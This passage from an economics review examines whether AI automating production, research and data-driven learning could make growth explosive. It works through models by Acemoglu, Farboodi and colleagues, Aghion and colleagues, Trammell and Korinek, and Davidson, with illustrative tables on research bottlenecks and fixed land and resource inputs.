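Automation might cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers, because people who lost their jobs in production could move into research. With λ equal to one, ten times as many researchers would make the same discoveries ten times as fast. By year 7, A would reach the level it would otherwise have reached in year 70. With β equal to 3, output would be growing by about 25 per cent a year in year 70, instead of 10 per cent. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new researchers are as good as the old ones and never get in each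 other's way.

### Would research turn to machines?

The calculation also assumes that researchers work on A. Past progress has mostly raised B, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that A has fallen. Acemoglu's *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (2003) offers an explanation based on what inventors can earn.

Suppose one invention would make all workers 1 per cent more productive and another would do the same for all machines. The first would save its users about 1 per cent of their wage bill, and the second about 1 per cent of what they pay for machines. If two thirds of income goes to workers and the rest to the owners of machines, the first invention is worth twice as much.

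Acemoglu's model has a fixed number of scientists, who can invent either goods that workers make or goods that machines make. They would rather save on an expensive input, but they would also rather sell to a large market, which favours the plentiful input. *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2000, an early draft) notes that these two effects balance exactly in the model. The reward for inventing each kind of good is then proportional to the total income of the input that makes it, either wages or the earnings of capital.

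When σ is below one, scientists' choice of what to work on keeps the income shares stable. If capital's share is high, scientists work on machines. Better machines make effective capital more plentiful, which lowers its share, and scientists go back to making workers more productive. Effective capital also grows through investment, so in the long run all net progress raises B. Scientists do just enough work on machines to replace inventions that go out of date.

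When σ is above one, the same incentives push the economy away from balance. Better machines now raise capital's share, which attracts more scientists to machines, which raises the share again. In the long run all the scientists may work on machines, in which case growth accelerates without limit. This is a Type I explosion, because Acemoglu's model assumes that β is zero, meaning that a fixed number of scientists can always improve technology by the same percentage each year. If ideas got harder to find, the scientists would produce the power law instead.

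In the published paper, another outcome is also possible when σ is above one. If scientists concentrate on helping workers, workers' share of income rises, which gives the scientists reason to continue. Consumption then grows at a constant rate, faster than capital does. In Acemoglu's 2000 draft, which concentrates on the case where inventions never go out of date, almost every starting point leads to the explosion. Since workers today earn about two thirds of income, an AI that made machines only slightly better substitutes for workers might not redirect research toward machines at once.

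If AI did all the work in production, capital would earn nearly all income, and an invention that helped workers would have almost no buyers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that researchers would then shift to improving machines, as long as that is about as easy as making workers more productive.

This shift is one justification for setting g₀ at 2 per cent, the rate at which research has been raising B. But 2 per cent may be too high. In the task-based models, part of the past rise in B came from automating more tasks. Once every task is automated, researchers can only improve machines at tasks they already do. Acemoglu also assumes that progress in one field does not help the other, so scientists who changed fields would have less existing work to build on. On the other hand, there may be easy improvements to machines that nobody has made because the rewards were greater in other research.

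### Learning from production

Firms also get better at making things by making them. Economists call this learning by doing, and Kenneth Arrow built it into a growth model in 1962. It needs no researchers, so it could raise A even if research stopped.

Learning by doing has existed as long as industry has, and it hasn't caused explosive growth. As long as labour is a bottleneck, a firm cannot produce much more without more workers, so it cannot learn much faster either. Groth and colleagues find that in a model of learning by doing, growth is slower than exponential when the population is constant.

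AI may change this because it learns from records of work and can also do the work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, economists at MIT, build a model in which data is a by-product of production. One of their examples is self-driving cars, which collect data on every journey. They also cite a 2026 Reuters report that Meta would start recording its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

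In the model, as in those of the previous section, output requires many tasks, and a worker or a machine can do each one. A worker's productivity is fixed. A machine's productivity in a task is

f × D^φ,

where D is the data on that task, f measures how useful the data is, and φ (phi) lies between zero and one. (The paper uses η for this exponent, but η already measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.) D starts at some level and rises by one unit for every unit of the task that anyone performs, whether a person or a machine. It never wears out.

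Data has diminishing returns because φ is below one. With φ at 0.2, the value used in most of the paper's illustrations, each doubling of the data makes machines 15 per cent more productive. The formula comes from machine learning, where researchers have found that a model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data.

More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and good enough to be worth using in new ones. Firms use a machine wherever it does a task more cheaply than a worker, so automation spreads as data accumulates. The people still doing a task produce the data that will later train a machine to do it, which Farboodi and colleagues describe as labour training its own replacement.

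### Data with a fixed stock of machines

Farboodi and colleagues first hold the number of machines constant. If tasks are complements, or not very close substitutes, machines eventually do almost everything, but it takes a very long time. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−φ/(1−φ)).

When φ is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so the elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the share to halve. In one simulation, automation is rapid until machines do about 95 per cent of tasks, and then it slows. Wages rise at first and then level off.

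The outcome can be different when tasks are very close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1/φ (5 in this example). Firms then put most of their machines into the few tasks with the most data, which produces still more data on those tasks. Automation can stall, and people keep the remaining tasks at wages that rise without limit. But if data on one task also helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over almost all the work, however easily one task can replace another.

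Data from a leading industry can also delay automation elsewhere. Suppose data on software development greatly improves coding machines but helps little with other work. As coding machines improve, they attract more capital, and other industries automate later.

Learning from production does not make growth accelerate if the stock of machines is fixed. Once machines do nearly all the work, their productivity rises with time as t^(φ/(1−φ)), or t^(1/4) if φ is 0.2. A constant number of researchers would produce the same power law if β were 4, so learning from production is no better than human research at sustaining growth when only data accumulates.

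### Why adding capital makes output infinite

Farboodi and colleagues then let people save and build more machines. They prove that output and consumption become infinite by some finite date, however strongly the tasks complement each other and however steeply the returns to data diminish. This is a Type II explosion, a stronger result than any model discussed so far has given.

They assume for this proof that all tasks are alike. Each task is then done in the same quantity, which equals total output, Y. If machines do a share γ (gamma) of the tasks, they produce γY altogether, and people produce the remaining (1 − γ)Y. Measuring output in units of what one worker produces, and taking f as one, this gives

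γY = D^φ K and (1 − γ)Y = L.

Adding the two equations gives

Y = D^φ K + L.

This is the formula for perfect substitution, with A equal to D^φ, and it does not depend on the elasticity between tasks. In the previous section, complementary tasks limited growth because machines could not do some of them. Here a machine can do any task from the start, even if badly, and firms move machines to wherever they are needed. Because this economy has no bottleneck, the proof does not show that an economy can escape a real one.

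The explosion comes from the way A rises. Data grows by Y each year. Capital grows by sY, less what wears out, so once growth is fast enough for wear not to matter, capital stays roughly in proportion to data, with K close to sD. When machines produce nearly everything,

growth of D per year = D^φ × K ≈ s × D^(1+φ).

This is the equation for a Type II explosion from the first section. Each doubling of data makes machines 15 per cent more productive, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 20 years, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 155 years of the start.

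Accumulating machines with a fixed A gives a constant growth rate, and accumulating data with a fixed K gives a declining one. When both accumulate, the growth rate of A is proportional to A, so it rises as A rises, whereas with human researchers it falls.

The table compares this with two of the earlier cases, using the same saving rate, depreciation and initial A. Here φ is 0.2, and the initial stock of data equals 48 years of current output, about what a long history of 2 per cent growth would have left. The calculations leave out output from workers. The figures show output growth in per cent per year. They are again illustrative and do not appear in the paper.

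| Year | Constant number of researchers (β = 3) | A rising 2% a year | Data from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 35 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 70 | 10 | 31 | 12 |
| 100 | 11 | 59 | 53 |
| 110 | 12 | 72 | 660 |
| 111 | 12 | 74 | infinite |

For about a century, the economy heading for a singularity grows more slowly than the one in which A rises by 2 per cent a year, because data from production at first raises A by only 0.4 per cent a year.

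The explosion could come sooner if people saved more. In the paper, people plan ahead, and their saving rate approaches 1/((1 + φ)η) as the explosion nears. If η is 1.35, the average in the survey of economists that Binder cites, that limit is about 62 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent used in the table.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The proof requires that data helps machines with every task. Suppose machines can never do 1 per cent of tasks, however much data exists, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Under the formula in the previous section, output could then never exceed 10,000 times what people could produce without machines. Growth would look explosive for a long time and then stop. Farboodi and colleagues recognise that AI cannot yet do some tasks at all, and that companies have to hire doctors, lawyers and others to create training data for them. They think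 this problem is probably temporary.

The proof also requires that more data can keep raising machines' productivity without limit. Machine-learning research shows that errors fall as data grows, but a machine with half the errors doesn't necessarily produce twice as much. A self-driving lorry that never crashes still carries only one load at a time. Farboodi and colleagues call the step from errors to productivity a substantial assumption. If that productivity had a ceiling, the model would become an AK economy with a fixed A, and growth would settle at a constant rate.

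Even without a ceiling, the result depends on the form of the returns to data. Suppose that each doubling of data added a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage. A would still rise without limit, but it would grow exponentially, and the explosion would be Type I. No one has economy-wide data that could distinguish these possibilities, and the 0.2 used for φ is an illustration, not an estimate.

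Other assumptions affect the timing more than the outcome. In the model, firms share all their data for free. If a thousand equal firms each kept their data private, each would have a thousandth as much, and with φ at 0.2, machines would be about a quarter as productive. Growth would start from a much lower level, perhaps too low for capital to sustain growth until firms had accumulated more data. A fast flow of new tasks would also leave people some work, as in the previous section, unless data on old tasks helped machines with the new ones.

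The most doubtful assumption seems to be that data turns into better machines without anyone working on it. Trammell and Korinek suggest that information from real production may complement research. Researchers would be needed to learn from the data, and without it they would run short of things to learn. If so, and if the researchers are people whose number does not grow, their work becomes the bottleneck however much data the economy produces. A then follows something closer to the power law, and growth accelerates slowly.

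### Is this still "capital only"?

Companies could remove that bottleneck by having AI turn the data into better AI, but the AI would then be doing research. The model by Farboodi and colleagues includes no research, so in one sense it describes an AI that improves only capital. But a capital-only model, as defined in the first section, holds the process of discovery constant, and in their model A improves faster as the economy grows.

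The equation for A makes the difference clearer. Since D equals A^(1/φ), the growth rate of A once machines do nearly all the work is

φ × K × A^(1−1/φ),

or 0.2 × K × A^(−4) when φ is 0.2. This is the research equation from the start of this section with λ equal to one, β equal to 4, and the number of machines in place of the number of researchers. An economy that learns automatically from production therefore follows the same path as one whose machines are its researchers.

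The infinite output in the data model comes from machines that improve themselves as a side effect of their work. "Capital only" is therefore a misleading description of the model, even though no machine in it does research. The label fits an economy in which human researchers improve the machines, or one in which A rises at a fixed rate, and any explosion in those economies is Type I.

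## How does the result change when AI also does research?

If AI does both research and production, output can become infinite at a finite date (a Type II explosion) instead of only growing faster and faster (Type I). The economy that learns from data also reached a Type II explosion, but AI researchers lead to one more directly, because higher output pays for more of them. The effect of automating only research is much less certain. On the usual estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth would not explode while people still did most of the other work.

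### Machines as researchers

In the previous section, the speed of progress depended on the number of researchers, R, and on how hard new ideas were to find. Suppose that machines now do the research, and that a fixed share of all machines works on it. R then rises in proportion to capital, K. Because people may still produce the goods, the equation here uses neutral productivity, Z, which multiplies all output:

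growth rate of Z = c × K^λ × Z^(−β).

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort adds, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Better technology raises output, people save part of the extra output, and their savings pay for machines, some of which do research that improves technology further. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether this loop gets stronger or weaker each time round.

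Suppose people still make all the goods, so Y = ZL, and L is constant. If Z rises by 1 per cent, so does output, and in time so does the stock of machines. The extra machines speed up research by λ per cent, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by β per cent. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If λ is smaller, growth falls towards zero.

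Aghion and colleagues prove the explosive case in their second example, where λ is one and β is below one. The difficulty is that capital takes time to build and so lags behind technology. If we leave out depreciation and choose convenient units, the two growth rates are

growth rate of Z = (K/Z) × Z^(1−β) and growth rate of K = Z/K.

Technology must outgrow capital. If they grew at the same rate, K/Z would stay constant, and capital would then grow at a constant rate while technology grew faster and faster, which is a contradiction. Multiplying the two growth rates cancels K/Z and leaves Z^(1−β). Since Z has the larger growth rate, that rate must exceed the square root of the product, Z^((1−β)/2). When β is one half, this minimum is the fourth root of Z, which rises by 19 per cent each time Z doubles. Growth therefore still explodes, though later than it would if capital kept up with technology.

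### How much of the work must machines do?

Machines do not have to do everything. In the third example by Aghion and colleagues, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, both in production and in research. Let α be the share of production work that machines do, and x the share of research work. A 1 per cent improvement in technology then raises output by 1/(1 − α) per cent once capital has caught up, as in Zeira's model. The number of machine researchers rises by the same percentage, and research speeds up by λx times that. Growth explodes if this gain outweighs β:

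γ = (1/(1 − α)) × (λx/β) > 1.

In the paper's worked case, machines do half the production work and half the research, and β is also one half. With λ at one, γ is 2, so output becomes infinite even though people still do half of both kinds of work. The original formula also allows a 1 per cent improvement in ideas to raise output by only v per cent, where v is less than one. γ would then be 2v, and growth would explode only if v were above one half.

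A β of one half is optimistic. Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is one third for the whole economy, which makes γ only one third when machines do half of each kind of work. The table uses that estimate and Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of three fifths to calculate the share of production that machines would have to do before growth exploded.

| Share of research that machines do | Production share needed, λ/β = 1/3 | Production share needed, λ/β = 3/5 |
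|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | 83% | 70% |
| 20% | 93% | 88% |
| 5% | 98% | 97% |

If machines do nearly all of production, they need to contribute only a little to research for growth to accelerate. Even if they do all of the research, they must still do a large part of production.

Korinek and Suh prove a similar result for an economy in which the same advance in AI automates both production and research. As in their other scenarios, machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. Their Proposition 11 states that output approaches infinity at a finite date once automation passes the level at which γ exceeds one. If λ is 1, β is 3, and machines automate production and research at the same pace, they would reach that level after automating three quarters of each. In a simulation with less restrictive assumptions about production and saving, this singularity comes shortly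 after year 10.

When machines do research as well, wages in the model also rise toward infinity, even as labour's share of income falls, because better technology keeps raising the value of work that either a person or a machine can do. In the other scenarios, wages stayed low after full automation because technology didn't improve.

These results depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is below one, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit growth, and growth does not explode until machines can do every task. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below one is the natural assumption for research. With an elasticity above one, ordinary investment in laboratories and computers would already have produced an explosion without AI.

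Gradual automation of research then gives steady growth. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining research tasks each year and σ between those tasks is 0.5, the effective effort of a constant number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, just as B did when automation spread through production. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology grows by two thirds of 1 per cent a year. Sustained growth of 2 per cent a year would require machines to take over 3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

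### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone, unlike automating production, may not speed growth up much. The table compares the possibilities, with illustrative calculations of output growth in per cent per year. It uses the earlier example, with a saving rate of 25 per cent, depreciation of 5 per cent and output per unit of capital that starts at one third. Technology improves by 2 per cent a year at first, λ is 1, β is 3, and the population is constant. When machines do research, they start out as productive as the people they replace.

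| Year | Machines produce, people research | People produce, machines research | Machines do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 7 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 35 | 8 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.7 | 88 |

If machines do both production and research, output in this example becomes infinite in about year 65. By then, an economy that automates only production is growing at less than 10 per cent a year. The two economies differ little for the first two decades, because the number of machine researchers grows slowly at first and ideas are getting harder to find.

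Once machines do all the production, growth is hyperbolic for any values of λ and β, as long as machines contribute something to research. Even if technology stood still, the number of machines would grow exponentially, and so would the number of machine researchers. Exponential growth in research effort is enough to make technology grow exponentially, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Better technology then makes the number of machines grow faster than exponentially, which speeds up research further. A higher β only delays the hyperbolic growth.

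When people still do the production, a λ/β of one third is too low for automated research to make growth explode. In the table, growth in year 35 is 1 per cent with machine researchers and 0.6 per cent with a constant number of human researchers. If the population grows, automating research raises long-run growth from one third to one half of the rate of population growth.

Trammell and Korinek argue that growth could still be very fast for a while. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If research effort kept growing at that pace, a λ/β of one third would let technology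 grow by about 28 per cent a year. A shortage of people to make the chips would eventually slow growth, but spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2 per cent of American GDP, so the limit could be some way off. During such a boom, researchers might also learn to automate production, which would make the explosion permanent.

λ/β could also be higher for machines than for people. An AI company can run many copies of its most capable model, whereas a growing human research workforce has to draw on less able people. It can also build one large system instead of many separate brains that communicate slowly. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. If ideas get harder to find partly because a person can consider only a few at a time, AI would face a lower β.

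Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons ideas might get harder to find. AI might escape the problem if the cause is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, but it would face the same shortage as human researchers if the cause is that fewer good ideas are left.

### The argument from increasing returns

Davidson (2021) used the same loop to explain economic history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of the past 10,000 years, better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the data he used, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900.

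Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer meant more people, which broke the loop, and growth in those countries settled at a steady rate. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, with AI systems taking the place of the extra people. The equations are the same as those Trammell and Korinek use for machine researchers, except that population, rather than capital, grows with output.

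A simple curve fitted to historical data on economic output would reach infinity in 2047. That date deserves little weight, because estimates of ancient output are uncertain and growth stopped accelerating more than a century ago. Davidson does not treat it as a forecast, and concludes that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

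*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) bases the argument on returns to scale. With technology held fixed, doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output. But more workers and machines also produce better technology, which everybody can use at once, so output more than doubles. Growth did not accelerate in the industrial era, because investment could not increase the number of workers. If AI can do their work, investment can expand every input, and increasing returns then make explosive growth the usual prediction.

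Their condition is that the returns to capital in production and λ/β add up to more than one. With λ/β at 0.32, output must rise by more than 0.68 per cent when capital rises by 1 per cent. This is the same threshold as in the case above where machines do all the research.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 per cent a year, their definition of explosive growth, without any improvement in technology. They estimate that a computer able to do a person's work would cost about $15,000. At that price, saving 20 per cent of output would be enough for growth that fast. An economy with capital-only AI could therefore be explosive by their definition, though its growth would not accelerate.

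Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their reasons for doubt include regulation, scarce inputs and the pace of automation. Their paper and Davidson's report both treat research as a single activity with one value of λ/β, but fields differ widely, and progress in one field can speed up another.

### When research fields speed each other up

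*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of fields and distinguishes two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, let the same budget run more AI researchers, who can improve software or design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

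Suppose that 1 per cent more AI research effort eventually makes AI software 0.9 per cent more efficient, which in turn provides 0.9 per cent more effort. Each round is smaller than the last, so software research alone does not cause an explosion. Now suppose machines also do 5 per cent of chip research. The earlier estimate for chips implies a λ/β of about 5, so the same 1 per cent of extra effort would eventually make chips 0.25 per cent better. With both gains, every 1 per cent of extra effort would produce 1.15 per cent more, and growth would explode. Only the λ/β for chips is an estimate, and the other inputs are assumed, but the example shows why a little automation outside software can matter so much.

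Software may not need the help. Trammell and Korinek cite a review which found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. This implies that λ/β is above one for software.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues base on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The economy in the table above took about 65 years with every job automated. The singularity comes sooner in the simulation largely because AI research has progressed quickly, whereas the table assumes that all technology is as hard to improve as the average. The six-year figure is weaker evidence than the condition itself because the simulation is deliberately simple.

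Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical tasks are essential, its effect on output may be modest unless it can also find ways to make those tasks more productive.

### Research that must happen in sequence

All of these models assume that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot hold for very large numbers of researchers. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to follow others.

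Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work, such as simulators and methods for coordinating AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

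If machines also did all the production, this last case would turn the Type II explosion back into Type I. For example, if research could never improve machines by more than 4 per cent a year, the growth rate of output would double about every 17 years but remain finite at every date, as it does with capital-only AI.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

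Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion. His criticism applies mainly to forecasts of when that would happen, including those that extrapolate from past research. Researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel. He proposes giving different-sized teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

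### Why inventors might hold back

Research also has to be profitable for companies to fund it. A company that invents a better product earns profits until somebody else invents a replacement, a process economists call creative destruction. If AI made inventions arrive faster and faster, each would earn profits for a shorter time, and companies would have less reason to fund the next one.

Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which each invention has one step that machines can do and one that needs people. As AI speeds up the machine step, the return to people's research falls. In the extreme case, where inventions follow one another without delay, that return drops to zero and growth tapers off. Trammell and Korinek add that many models of this type already assume that capital does all the research, yet do not predict explosive growth. Progress in these models is slow because faster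 progress would not be profitable.

This objection applies to research that competing companies fund with temporary profits. It is weaker if governments fund research, or if one company owns a long series of improvements and doesn't mind replacing its own products. So it gives more reason to doubt that markets alone would produce a Type II explosion than to doubt that one is possible.

### Bottlenecks inside research

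Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up research in a field: the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the field's research. The earlier formula for a ceiling on output shows why the last one matters. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a field's research, measured by cost, and does it infinitely fast. If σ between research tasks is 0.5, research in that field goes only ten times as fast. When ideas are as hard to find as in the table above, a single tenfold increase in research speed gives a long burst of progress but no explosion.

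Physical limits can be a bottleneck even if machines do all the work. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more efficient power stations can become. An economy that needs both computing and electricity gains less and less from faster computing.

Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. In the example with σ at 0.5, raising the machines' share of research from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the ceiling on research speed from ten times today's speed to a hundred times. If the machines' share rises quickly enough, the ceiling rises fast enough that it does not slow research. How quickly AI takes over the last few research tasks may therefore matter more than how well it does the rest.

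## Would land, energy and materials stop the acceleration?

In the models so far, an economy whose machines do all the work can make more of everything it needs. But in a real economy, land, copper and sunlight are limited. If AI improves only capital, an input in fixed supply eventually ends the acceleration, even if that input plays a small part in production.

Growth could accelerate for more than a century before settling near 20 per cent a year if natural resources keep earning 5 per cent of income or less, as they do now, and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. But if machines cannot make up for a shortage of resources, growth would peak within a few decades and then fall back to about 1 per cent a year.

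### Growth with a fixed supply of land

Trammell and Korinek add a third input, W, which they call land for short. It stands for every natural resource that the economy cannot produce:

Y = Z × F(K, L)^α × W^(1−α).

Here α is the share of income that capital and labour earn together, and landowners receive the rest. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of one between land and the other inputs, so these shares never change.

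Once machines can do all the work, F is simply the number of machines plus the number of workers, and machines soon dominate it. Land does not grow, so

growth rate of Y = g + α × growth rate of K,

where g is the growth rate of neutral productivity, Z. On a steady path, capital grows as fast as output, which gives

growth rate of Y = g / (1 − α).

This rate is constant, so land turns a Type I explosion into ordinary exponential growth. Zeira's model of partial automation gave the same formula, with labour in place of land because people did the tasks that machines could not.

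The constant rate can still be very high. Suppose Z grows by 1 per cent a year. Before automation, capital's exponent, α, is about one third and output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If land earns 5 per cent of income, full automation raises α to 0.95 and growth to 20 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek therefore describe the loss of super-exponential growth as a technicality when α is close to one.

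The factor of 20 applies when progress makes both land and machines more productive. If only machines improve, output is (AK)^α × W^(1−α), and the earlier Cobb–Douglas result applies with land in place of labour. Output then grows at αg/(1 − α), or 19 times g. If g is 1 per cent a year, output grows at 19 per cent rather than 20 because land does not improve.

The result depends heavily on land's share. With neutral progress of 1 per cent a year, a share of 3 per cent would allow growth of 33 per cent a year, a share of 10 per cent would allow 10 per cent, and a share of 20 per cent would allow 5 per cent.

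If technology stands still, growth eventually stops, because each new machine has less land to work with. With land's share at 5 per cent, this takes a very long time. In the AK example, output growth would start at 3.2 per cent a year and take about 190 years to halve. Output would stop rising at about 16,000 times its starting level.

Land can also reduce wages. More capital never lowers the average wage in a model without land, but once land is included, workers compete for it with a growing number of machines. Trammell and Korinek find that the wage then stagnates in the long run even if technology helps workers and machines equally. If only machines improve and they replace workers perfectly, the wage falls. With land's share at 5 per cent, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20.

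### When machines cannot make up for missing resources

Land might instead be a gross complement to machines, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. A factory that runs short of copper may gain little from extra robots. Trammell and Korinek note that such an input eventually stops growth from capital alone, even if AI does every job, and that the share of income going to its owners rises towards one. Output can then grow only as fast as people learn to get more from each unit of the resource.

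The table compares three economies in which machines do all the work and Z grows by 1 per cent a year. Saving, depreciation and initial output per unit of capital are the same as in the AK example. In the two economies with scarce resources, resource owners initially receive 5 per cent of income. The figures are illustrative calculations, and growth is in per cent per year.

| Year | Growth, no scarce resource | Growth, elasticity of 1 | Growth, elasticity of 0.5 | Resource owners' income share, elasticity of 0.5 |
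|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5% |
| 35 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 70 | 13 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 53% |
| 140 | 30 | 14 | 1.2 | 82% |
| Long run | no limit | 20 | 1 | 100% |

With an elasticity of one, growth is still rising after 140 years, longer than a human lifetime, although the model does not allow it to accelerate forever. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth peaks at just over 5 per cent after about 30 years. At any given level of technology, output in that economy cannot exceed 20 times what it was when automation began.

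In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They think growth could realistically follow one of these paths until land or energy becomes scarce.

### Land and the source of progress

The table assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, but with human researchers it probably would not. Without land, output growth accelerated even as the growth rate of A fell, because the level of A kept rising. With land, this no longer happens, because long-run output growth is a multiple of the growth rate of A. With a constant number of researchers, β at 3 and land's share at 5 per cent, output growth starts at 5 per cent a year, peaks at about 6.6 per cent around year 70 and then declines. Without land, it would reach 10 per cent by year 70 and keep rising.

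This is probably the most realistic of the capital-only cases, and its acceleration is too small to distinguish from a long boom.

Land matters much less if machines also do the research. As the previous section showed, output then becomes infinite at a finite date if the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1 − λ/β. With λ/β at one third, the exponent must be above two thirds. Full automation with a land share of 5 per cent gives an exponent of 0.95, so the Type II explosion still occurs. The condition is much harder to meet if resources are strong complements to machines, because output then rises only in proportion to Z, as it did when people still made all the goods, and λ/β must exceed one.

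Learning from production can also keep growth accelerating when land earns a small share of income. In the data model of Farboodi and colleagues, with land added and φ set to 0.2, growth still explodes as long as that share is below a sixth.

Hanson found a similar division in his model of machine intelligence. He doesn't include land explicitly, but he assumes that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output, to rule out growth that accelerates for ever. His exponents on labour, computers and other capital add up to 0.77, and the 0.23 shortfall from 1 has the same effect as an input in fixed supply. Despite this drag, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year when machines replace workers, mainly because he assumes that the price of computers halves every two years.

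He then lets technology improve with experience in production. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. Diminishing returns held growth steady when technology improved at a fixed pace, but they are too weak to do so when it improves with output.

### What natural resources earn

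Income shares are the main evidence on whether resources are complements to machines. If resources are complements, their owners' share of income should rise as capital and labour outgrow the resource supply.

So far they have not. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, calculate what the world pays for underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Since 1970 these payments have stayed below 5 per cent of world income, with no trend, and they are now about 3 per cent. Meanwhile, the world's population doubled and the capital stock grew even faster, while the use of farmland, fresh water, timber and wild fish grew much more slowly than either. They infer that the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs is close to one.

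They trust this estimate only for economies near the size of those already observed, because they want to know how a moderately larger population would affect incomes. An AI-driven boom would go far outside that range. Their formula shows how much the data can rule out:

resource share / other inputs' share ∝ (resources / other inputs)^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If other inputs doubled relative to resources, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the resource share from 3 per cent to 5.8 per cent, which a careful observer would probably notice. An elasticity of 0.9 would raise it only to 3.2 per cent, too little to detect when oil prices move the share up and down every year.

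The same formula suggests that an elasticity of 0.9 would not matter for a long time. If other inputs grew a hundredfold relative to resources, the resource share would reach about 5 per cent, and after a millionfold increase it would be 13 per cent. So the data are compatible with a resource limit that eventually stops growth from capital alone, but if σ is close to one, the economy would grow enormously before reaching that limit.

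One reason to be less confident is that Eden and Kuruc's measure leaves out the land under homes, offices and shops. If the economy could not build upwards or outwards to make up for a shortage of this land, the fixed share would be larger than 3 per cent and the long-run growth rate lower.

A stable share of costs going to resources does not prove that they are easy to replace. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) fits a model to American data on fossil fuel and finds that firms can hardly replace energy with capital and labour in the short run. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, however, inventors turned to technology that saves energy, so energy was much easier to replace over decades than over years. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) extends the model to the world economy,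 and in that version research keeps the share of costs going to resources fairly stable.

If they are right, the share has been stable because people kept inventing ways to use less energy. That is a problem for capital-only AI, because machines would multiply quickly while human researchers still developed resource-saving technology at the old pace. An economy growing by 20 per cent a year doubles in less than four years, far less time than economies took to respond to the oil shocks. So the short-run elasticity may describe a very fast boom better than the long-run one. But machines can build solar panels and power stations, so energy is not in fixed supply, and these estimates do not measure how scarce land or sunlight would be.

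### How far sunlight and ores would stretch

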